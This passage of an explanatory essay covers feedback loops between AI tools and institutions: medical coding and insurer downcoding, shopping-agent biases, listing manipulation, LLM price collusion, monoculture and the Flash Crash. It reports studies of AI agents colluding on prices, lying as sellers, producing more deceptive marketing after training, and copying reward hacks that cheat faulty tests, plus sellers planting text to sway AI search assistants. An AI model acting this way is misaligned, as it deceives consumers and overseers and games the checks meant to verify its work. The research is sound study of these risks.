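Insurers have begun to respond with automatic downcoding and lower rates. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which brought insurers, hospitals and developers together in January 2026, describes algorithms that lower the billing level of visits that look unusual and others that compare a doctor's codes with those of similar doctors. Cigna, a large insurer, introduced automatic downcoding for six visit codes in October 2025, according to a report collected in KFF Health News' *Sen. Cassidy Accuses Doc Association Of 'Abusing' CPT Coding System*.

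The American Hospital Association objects that such programmes often cut payments without anyone reading the medical record, and that insurers often reverse the cuts on appeal. Several insurers have paused or dropped their policies after opposition from doctors and state regulators, and lawmakers in Missouri and Indiana have introduced bills to restrict the use of AI in downcoding. The effect on total costs is still unknown.

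Insurers sometimes favour higher codes. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers more for members who look sicker. The American Hospital Association cites a 2025 estimate by MedPAC, a body that advises Congress, that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these insurers.

A general rate cut can hold down spending without reducing coding intensity. Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 patients and code 40 of the stays as complex. An insurer pays $10,000 for a simple stay and $20,000 for a complex one, so each hospital earns $1.4 million. Coding AI raises the number of stays coded as complex to 60 at any hospital that uses it, and the insurer cuts all its rates to keep total spending at $2.8 million.

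| Who uses coding AI | Rates, compared with the start | Hospital A earns | Hospital B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | $1.40 million | $1.40 million |
| Only A | 93.3% | $1.49 million | $1.31 million |
| Both | 87.5% | $1.40 million | $1.40 million |

Hospital B loses money until it adopts AI too. After that, both hospitals earn what they did at the start, minus the cost of the software, and the number of complex stays is 50% higher. Neither hospital responds to the lower rates by coding less, because a diagnosis that software finds costs almost nothing to add.

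Real rate cuts are less precise than this, but the Peterson Health Technology Institute warns of the same harm to providers without AI, which are disproportionately small, rural and independent.

### Prior authorisation

Insurers and doctors also use AI in *prior authorisation*, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before providing certain treatments. The Peterson Health Technology Institute cites estimates that each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. Providers can now use AI to write requests and appeals, and insurers can use it to sort and assess them.

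Several participants in the institute's workshop described "bot wars", in which automated messages multiply the exchanges over a single request. One provider complained, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing." The extra rounds can raise the total cost of a request even if each round is cheaper. If AI cut the combined cost of a round from $70 to $30 but led to three rounds instead of one, the request would cost $90 instead of $70.

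Some of the extra exchanges would be worthwhile, because easier appeals would probably overturn more bad decisions. Patients and providers appeal only 12% of denials in Medicare Advantage, and 82% of those appeals succeed, so about a tenth of all denials are reversed. The success rate might fall if easier appeals led people to contest weaker cases.

AI can also reduce exchanges if both sides work from the same requirements. Optum Rx, which manages drug benefits, tested a system with the Cleveland Clinic and reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information. These are the company's own results, and they may be hard to repeat widely because insurers' rules differ. Four major insurers between them require prior authorisation for more than 5,000 procedure codes, and only 3% of those codes are on all four lists.

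### Amplification or offsetting?

The evidence fits hospitals pushing coding intensity up on their own better than it fits hospitals and insurers amplifying each other. Hospitals already had a reason to record more diagnoses, AI made this easier, and insurers are responding by paying less for them. In the linear loop, the insurers' response is damping, and it may offset much of the extra spending even if it barely reduces coding intensity.

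Insurers' scrutiny could still lead hospitals to code more. One qualifying diagnosis is often enough to move a stay up a tier, so a hospital that expects the insurer to reject some diagnoses has a reason to list several. The chief financial officer of HCA, the largest publicly traded hospital chain in the United States, described the company's AI as a response to growing denials and underpayments, according to a CNA report. That supports the idea that insurers' behaviour encourages hospitals to adopt AI, but doesn't show that it leads them to code more.

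The case for joint amplification is stronger in administrative work. Automated denials make automated appeals more valuable, and many automated requests make automated review more valuable. Whaley calls this an "administrative arms race". So far the evidence is mostly statements from executives and workshop participants, and even the amounts spent are unclear. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, also reported by CNA, estimated that insurers spent about $50 million on healthcare AI in 2025, compared with $1 billion for health systems. Yet UnitedHealth, whose businesses include a large insurer, hopes to invest nearly $1.5 billion in AI in 2026. That figure and the survey's $50 million probably count different things.

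To settle the question, researchers would need to know when each hospital turned on its coding tools, when each insurer began downcoding, and what the insurer finally paid after appeals. They could then compare patients of different insurers within the same hospital. After one insurer starts downcoding, the response is reinforcing if the hospital's coding intensity rises faster for that insurer's patients than for other patients, and damping if it rises more slowly. This comparison would miss the effect if a hospital changed its coding for all patients at once, so the researchers would also need hospitals with few patients from that insurer.

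Payment data alone can't separate newly found illness from upcoding. To tell them apart, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of charts without knowing which diagnoses AI had suggested. Hospitals and insurers would also have to disclose what they spend on each claim, including software and appeals, to show whether lower payments save money overall, because the fall in payments could be smaller than the cost of achieving it.

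## Markets in which AI agents buy, sell and compete for attention

In medical billing, the software on both sides works within payment rules that people wrote. No comparable rules govern how an AI agent shops for someone, so its choices depend on its own habits, and sellers have a reason to learn those habits and tailor what they write to them.

A single AI model may choose products for millions of people in much the same way, and a seller can run it hundreds of times on a copy of a shop page before changing the real one. Human shoppers also have habits, but these vary from person to person and sellers learn about them slowly.

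### Which product the agent picks

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured these habits in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, using real Amazon listings for goods such as toothpaste and washing machines. The agent saw a screenshot and had to buy something that would suit a typical person. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of eight product categories, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products' positions and randomly varying their prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

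All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner.

Allouah and colleagues fitted a logit model, in which each feature multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by a fixed amount. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label multiplies those odds by about 2.9, which raises a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) to 24.3%.

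| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

The last row applies the same formula to the published estimates for position. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. People also favour items near the top of a page, and the study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that AI agents are more biased than the shoppers they replace.

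A model update can also change these habits abruptly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and market shares shifted substantially. A seller who had tailored a listing to the preview would have had to redo it.

### When a seller rewrites its listing

Allouah and colleagues then let one seller respond. They recorded each product's share of purchases over 200 trials and randomly chose one product that had sold at least once. A second model, acting for the seller, received the page, the product's features and every competitor's share. It rewrote the product's description under instructions not to invent features. The buying agent then repeated the same 200 trials.

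The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share didn't change significantly in 75% of the combinations of product category and buyer, and it rose by 9 to 24 points in the rest. A seller who tried several descriptions and kept the best could probably do better than these averages.

Only one of the eight sellers rewrote its listing in this test. Their shares add up to 100%, so the other seven lost whatever that seller gained. If all eight rewrote their listings equally well, the gains would cancel out and each seller would still have paid for the rewriting. Buyers might benefit if the new descriptions were more informative. Allouah and colleagues didn't test adoption by several sellers, which they note could either amplify or dampen the effect.

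*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) cites work on attacks on AI search assistants, in which sellers planted text on their pages to promote their own products and discredit their rivals'. Each seller had a reason to do this, but as the attacks spread, the assistants recommended all the products less often.

### How much a sentence is worth

Buecheler and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment on seller influence rather than replicating the mock shop. In 113,472 trials with seven models, an agent chose between two products with the same price, rating and specifications. One product's description contained an extra sentence, such as "Recommended by audio experts." The researchers measured the value of that sentence as the price increase at which the agent chose the product only half the time.

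For GPT-4o, an expert recommendation was worth 19.8% of the price of a pair of headphones. A claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the product was worth 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 item, while "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the customer claim every time and the one with the stock warning 95% of the time, so a test that didn't vary prices would have made the two claims look about equally effective.

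The models again differed widely. For Claude Sonnet, the experts' recommendation offset a price increase of only 1.6%, mainly because that model is very sensitive to price, and the stock warning made it less likely to choose a product. The agents also tended to choose whichever product came first. GPT-4o did so in 56% of trials, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B in about 97%.

The experiment treated every added sentence as true, and a rational shopper might well pay more for a product that experts recommend. But an agent that cannot check whether experts recommend a product could pay the same premium when the claim is false.

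### When the marketplace exploits the agent too

Marketplaces can also exploit an agent's habits, because they decide the order in which products appear. Affonso's *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates this with an agent whose biases come partly from the mock-shop results. The agent scores each product as 0.15 times its quality, minus 0.30 times its price, plus any bias effects. Position can add 1.30 to the score, while differences in quality and price usually amount to only about 0.15, so a worse product at the top will usually beat a better one further down.

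*Institutional AI* (2026) summarises the result as platforms and sellers independently learning complementary strategies that harm consumers, without any agreement between them. This would be joint amplification, in which both sides exploit the shopper's agent. The effect persisted when Affonso tripled the weight on quality and made all the biases equal, but the firms were simulated.

### Markets where sellers can lie

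*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o played both the buyers and the sellers. Sellers knew whether a product was high or low quality, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings. The platform fixed the prices. An honest sale earned the seller $4 for a high-quality product and $1 for a low-quality one, but selling a low-quality product as high-quality earned $6 and cost the buyer $4.

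In some runs, sellers could also back a claim with a *warrant*, an $8 deposit that they lost if a buyer proved the claim false. A challenge cost the buyer $1. A seller who lied under a warrant made $6 if no buyer challenged the claim and lost $2 if one did, so honesty paid better once buyers challenged more than a quarter of the lies. Buyers had good reason to challenge, because a deceived buyer who did so ended up $3 ahead.

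| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of falsely advertised products | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' net benefit | 776 | 1,485 |

With warrants, the share of sales that involved a lie fell from about 13% to 3%. Warrants are a damping response because they lower the reward for exaggerating. They work like the refundable entry fee that curl's maintainer rejected. They were practical here because a buyer could prove a lie for $1 without any dispute. Lei and colleagues also cite an experiment in which warrants reduced cheating by AI sellers dealing with human buyers, so the evidence isn't limited to simulated buyers.

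The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. When sellers received messages about financial pressure and could talk to one another, false sales under ratings alone averaged only 7 to 10, a larger fall than warrants had produced. Adding warrants cut false sales almost to zero under two kinds of pressure, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 when the messages described a price war, which was fictional because the platform set all the prices.

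### Moloch's Bargain

The sellers in Lei and colleagues' study kept the same model and adapted only through their memory of past rounds. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead retrained models on the outputs that won over an audience. The title takes "Moloch" from an essay by Scott Alexander, where it stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two texts, commented on them and chose one. *Rejection fine-tuning* trained each model on the text that most of the audience preferred. *Text feedback* also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' writing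 for false claims and other harms.

The paper's summary pairs each gain with a harm:

- a 6.3% rise in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing
- a 4.9% rise in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation
- a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation

The harms are relative increases from low starting points, while the gains are percentage points above 50%. A 6.3% rise in sales means that the simulated audience preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's 56.3% of the time. The audience made no actual purchases and couldn't reject both products.

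| Task | Wins against the untrained model | Share of texts with the harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 56.3% (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | 2.28% to 2.60% (Llama, text feedback) |
| Elections | 54.9% (Llama, text feedback) | 5.70% to 6.97% (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) |
| Social media | 57.5% (Qwen, text feedback) | 1.66% to 4.79% (Qwen, text feedback) |

Only the social media pair comes from a single model trained in a single way. The number of posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, but Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29% with text feedback.

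The evidence on deceptive marketing is much weaker. The 14% increase amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. Three checks of the untrained model's pitches flagged between 18 and 26 as deceptive, so the increase is smaller than the variation between checks. The 6.3-point gain came from the Llama model, whose deception increased by only 5.7%.

The results also depend on how the audience is simulated. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and type of area instead of by biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still increased, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

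The gain in persuasiveness carries over to people. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result. But neither the participants nor the simulated audience faced the consequences of a purchase. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product information didn't mention the material. A real customer could return the case or leave a bad review, which would lower the reward for such claims, but the simulation doesn't include these responses.

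These experiments can't show a race between competitors because only the writer adapts. But a trained model beats an untrained rival, which suggests how a race could start. If every seller trained its model this way, the advantages would cancel out, as with the rewritten listings, but any added deception would remain.

### Pricing algorithms

Sellers can also use AI to set prices, and there is stronger evidence that mutual adaptation amplifies an outcome in this case. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no information about the market.

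Both used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of how profitable each price is likely to be in the long run, given the prices that both firms charged last time. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best value available next)

Here *α* is the speed of learning and *δ* is the weight on future profit. The program usually chooses the price with the highest value but sometimes picks one at random to learn more.

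Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by profit, on a scale from 0% for ordinary competition to 100% for a monopoly. The programs reached 70–90%. If one firm cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to the high price. When the researchers reduced *δ* to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little, the figure fell to 16%. This suggests that the threat of punishment kept prices high, although other economists argue that such results can come from programs that explore too little.

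The programs learned slowly, taking an average of 850,000 periods to settle with typical settings. At one price change a day, that would be more than 2,000 years. Prices started rising much earlier, but sceptics still had reason to doubt that firms would ever see the same result in practice.

Language models remove the delay because their training already includes information about markets. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested GPT-4 in the same kind of market, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Pairs of agents reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 periods, and a later version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2. Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices. Agents charged less when their instructions mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales than when the instructions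 just repeated the aim of making a profit.

The agents' plans rarely mentioned price wars, and nearly every mention was about avoiding one. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it again. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises a study by Assad and colleagues of places with two competing stations. Profit margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The linear loop predicts this pattern for joint amplification, where the extra rise appears only if both sides adapt. However, the stations chose when to adopt the software, so the comparison is less reliable than an experiment.

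### How easily collusion breaks down

Most of the early experiments used identical sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used different kinds of sellers, built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents aimed for long-run profit, and short-sighted ones aimed for immediate profit.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
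| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals or data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

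Lee found that collusion can persist with four sellers. In markets where all four used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 79% of the possible extra profit, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT-5 nano earned none, because its prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion, and adding Gemini tended to increase it.

In the mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took more customers. The incentive to undercut is strong in this market. If three firms hold the monopoly price of about 2.05 and the fourth charges 1.50, the fourth firm's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, while each other firm's profit drops to 0.08.

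### What the law can reach

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, which these agents never make. Lee's results add a practical difficulty, because a regulator who penalised the firm that raised prices first would miss the firms that profited most.

One legal approach is to restrict the data that competitors share. The US Justice Department took this approach in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the theory behind the case. But in their experiment one seller had less data than the other, whereas a ban on sharing would normally affect everyone, so their result is only indirect evidence for a ban.

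Another approach is to hold firms responsible for understanding their own software. In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, the Justice Department official Daniel Glad said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." This standard may be hard to apply when a harmless-looking phrase in the instructions can raise prices.

Telling agents not to collude is the simplest remedy, but the evidence on whether it works conflicts. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to such an instruction. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which prohibiting collusion in the agents' instructions didn't reduce it, but external enforcement did.

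### New rules for AI shoppers

Shops and AI companies are starting to build sales channels for agents. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which lets people buy products inside ChatGPT. It also introduced a technical standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Standards like this let an agent read product data directly instead of looking at a web page.

Giving shopping agents a ranked list of product data instead of a shop page doesn't remove their biases. When Allouah and colleagues tested this, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. All three still favoured products with the "Overall Pick" label. Whoever orders the list and awards the labels therefore keeps much of their influence over sales.

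The format of product information can also change how much a seller's claim is worth. Buecheler and colleagues tested Jev, a model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of writing text. A seller's claim about 10,000 customers was worth 2.0% of the price when Jev received the product information as ordinary text, but 10.8% when it received the same information as structured data. A marketplace that changes its data format may therefore change which sellers win, even unintentionally.

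Advertising may need new rules too, because agents are less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored". Suppose a product has a 10% chance of being chosen, and an advertisement moves it from the bottom row to the top and adds that label. Based on estimates from the mock shop, its chance would rise to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sellers would have little reason to pay for that placement if most of their customers used Gemini. Allouah and colleagues suggest that platforms could instead earn money by improving sellers' titles and images, which would give platforms a reason to tailor listings to agents.

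Marketplaces could also use their rankings to lower prices. Keppo and colleagues cite a proposal by Johnson and colleagues to give more prominence to sellers who charge less. The proposal was designed for Q-learning programs, and language models may respond differently.

AI companies can restrict what sellers train their models to do. El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on election content, but OpenAI's service rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

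## How speed and shared models change the loop

A seller's AI agent can rewrite a listing and test it hundreds of times in an afternoon, while a marketplace may take months to change its rules and a regulator may take years. Trivedi and colleagues call this difference in speed *temporal asymmetry*. The linear loop gives the level at which a proxy would settle, but whether the proxy reaches that level depends on how fast each side reacts and whether many agents react the same way at once.

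### The slower side leads

In a *Stackelberg game*, the leader moves first and the follower responds. Most research on strategic classification makes the institution the leader. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order depends on speed. The slower party leads, because its choice stays in place long enough for the other to respond fully.

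If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can work out which emails get past it, so the filter's operator leads and the spammers follow. If the operator retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, and they need emails that will still get through after the filter has adapted. Zrnic and colleagues also cite a study of ride-share drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and came back once fares had risen.

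An institution can do better by following. Suppose it predicts an outcome that rises by 1 for each unit of an honest score. Honest scores have a standard deviation of 1, and applicants can inflate theirs by up to 2 units. Formulas from Zrnic and colleagues then give:

| Who leads | Inflation | Weight on the score | Applicants' gain | Institution's added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
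| Applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the institution moves first, the weight it gives the score is already fixed, so applicants inflate their scores as far as they can. The institution expects this and gives the score little weight. When applicants move first, they inflate less because more inflation would lead the institution to lower the weight, and both sides end up better off.

The example depends on the special assumptions that everyone inflates by the same amount and that the institution's formula has no constant term to subtract the inflation. Zrnic and colleagues get a similar result without uniform inflation, for yes-or-no decisions where only people who should be rejected manipulate their data. In both cases, though, the applicants act as a group. A single applicant can't change the weight, so they have no reason to hold back.

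If an AI agent adapts in hours and an institution revises its rules once a year, the institution leads and the agent responds. The institution can therefore choose a rule with the agents' response in mind, as the institution in Frankel and Kartik's model does when it commits to underusing a signal. It loses this advantage if it refits the rule to last year's data. A slow institution would have to estimate the response in advance, because finding the better rule by trial and error would take too long. The simulations by Zrnic and colleagues ran for 50,000 rounds.

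Fast agents also profit from a loophole for longer. If an institution revises its rules once a year, billing staff who take six months to find a loophole have six months left to use it, while an agent that finds it in a day has 364 days.

### Why late corrections overshoot

Slow institutions often work from old figures. For example, a 2024 study by Crespin and colleagues used hospital coding data that ended in 2019.

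Suppose AI tools have raised a proxy by 1, and the institution wants to return it to its old level. Each year it cuts the reward by 0.75 for every unit of excess in its latest figures, or raises the reward if the proxy has fallen below that level. Producers supply 0.8 units less for each unit of reward they lose, and their agents adjust within hours. Each unit of excess in the figures therefore lowers the proxy by 0.6. The table shows how far the proxy is above its old level.

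| Year | Current figures | Figures one year old | Figures two years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.06 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.03 | −0.44 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.32 | −0.80 |
| 6 | 0.00 | −0.06 | −1.04 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.14 | −0.92 |

The institution's response is damping in every column. With two-year-old figures, however, the institution keeps cutting the reward for two years after the excess has gone, and the proxy falls further below its old level than it ever rose above it. With three-year-old figures, the swings would grow each time.

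Cuts a fifth as large would prevent the overshoot even with two-year-old figures, but a quarter of the excess would remain after ten years. Newer figures would help more than smaller cuts. Infrequent rule changes aren't a problem in themselves, as long as the institution measures the response to one change before making the next. Anagnostides and colleagues cite work in which learning is more stable when models update and people respond on different timescales.

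### Several learners, one population

Most people deal with more than one algorithm. Travel times depend on the forecasts of several navigation apps, and students tailor their applications to several universities. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extended the theory of retraining to such cases. Let *ρᵢ* be the single-learner ratio *ρ* for learner *i*, except that *L* now measures how far that learner's data shift when any of the models change. Retraining converges to a unique stable set of models if

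√(*ρ*₁² + *ρ*₂² + … + *ρₙ*²) < 1

Several learners can have a large combined effect even if each has a modest effect alone. In the coin example, one institution with a feedback strength of 0.3 settled at a weight of 0.143. If two such institutions act on the same people, the real effect of the feature is 0.1 plus 0.3 times the sum of their weights, and both settle at 0.25. With three, the weights rise to 0.5, the largest value that gives a valid probability, and the feature then determines the outcome completely. The combined ratio is still only 0.9, which meets the convergence condition, so models can converge even when their effect is large.

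Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that push outcomes away from what was predicted, as when a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers off a road. If every learner makes small enough adjustments, the models converge to a stable set that is also optimal. But for any fixed learning rate, the system becomes *chaotic* if the models' combined influence on outcomes is large enough, meaning roughly that almost identical starting points can lead to very different paths.

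In their simulation, a model divides a total weight of 1 between two features, and the stable weight on the first is 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.05, a combined influence of 14 and a starting weight of 0.2, their formula gives 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, so the weight swings above and below 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight rises smoothly toward 0.7, through 0.53, 0.65 and 0.68.

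At the higher rate, the weight stops settling once the combined influence passes about 8.5. If each learner has an influence of 1, the weight settles when eight learners share a population but keeps swinging when a ninth joins, even though none of them has changed its method. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for no-regret learners doesn't rule out these swings, because it concerns the average over many rounds.

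In the proof of chaos, all learners start from the same model and use the same learning rate, so they overshoot together. If the learners differed, their errors might partly cancel out.

### When everyone relies on the same model

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when the algorithm is better than the people it replaces. This can happen while conditions stay the same. The more common worry is that all the decision-makers will fail at once when conditions change.

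Suppose two firms, in random order, each hire one of three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0. A firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. Both make mistakes, but the human puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. One of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use then gives these average values for the person hired:

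| Firm 1 uses | Firm 2 uses | Firm 1's hire | Firm 2's hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Algorithm | Human | 6.38 | 6.14 |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 6.18 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it. The loss falls on whichever firm hires second, because a shared ranking gives it the second name on a list that may be wrong, instead of the second opinion its own evaluator would provide.

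The loss here is only about half a percent, and it would disappear if the algorithm put the best candidate first 61% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly finds that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in a related hiring market.

Buying from different AI companies may not restore much independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would produce a match 33% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

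Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That figure would be 0.3% if the firms' choices were unrelated and 75% if they all used one model. However, the firms were filling the same job, so accurate human recruiters would also have turned down many of the same people. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that models that fail on the same hard questions will look dependent if the baseline ignores difficulty. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that someone is rejected everywhere.

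Identical copies of a model add very little independent information. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three leading models from different companies on 568 questions, although some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

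Agents can act alike without copying one another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee that replaced finance professionals with language models. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, so they were less prone to herding. But agents that share a model can still make the same mistake at the same moment, even if each judges independently.

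It's unclear whether this makes markets worse overall. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that trading agents tended to share the same failures to correct prices, and that more capable agents did so more. Yet adding more AI traders consistently brought prices closer to the true value.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up a tactic from one another without retraining. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or break its instructions and cheat to pass.

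One of the models cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. The institution here is an automated check, and the proxy is a passed test. Each cheat the check accepts becomes an example for the next agents, so the loop can repeat several times in one working session.

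Late correction only partly reduced copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when a note in the record explained that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission, and that even a rejected cheat shows other agents a method that works.

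The habit of cheating could also carry over to a new task. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated. Nothing in these networks marked a cheat as accepted, but where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

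All the agents in these networks ran on the same model, so they shared its weakness. Claude Opus 5.5, tested separately, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere. In a study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Cheating also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results show how readily cheating can spread once it starts, but they don't measure how often it starts in ordinary use.

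### The Flash Crash and the slow repair

On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another within seconds caused a fall in US share prices known as the Flash Crash. The Dow Jones Industrial Average dropped nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

An order to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, triggered the flash crash of May 6, 2010. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the seller used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program used volume to estimate how much the market could absorb, but its own sales could raise volume by prompting other programs to trade. If each contract it sold led to five contracts of trading in total, the program would sell another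 0.45 contracts in the next minute. If each led to about 11, the program would sell one more contract for every contract it had sold, which is a loop gain of 1.

Those last figures are only illustrative, but regulators' staff also concluded that high trading volume is not necessarily a reliable sign of liquidity, especially when prices are volatile. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the passage.

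The repair took far longer than the crash:

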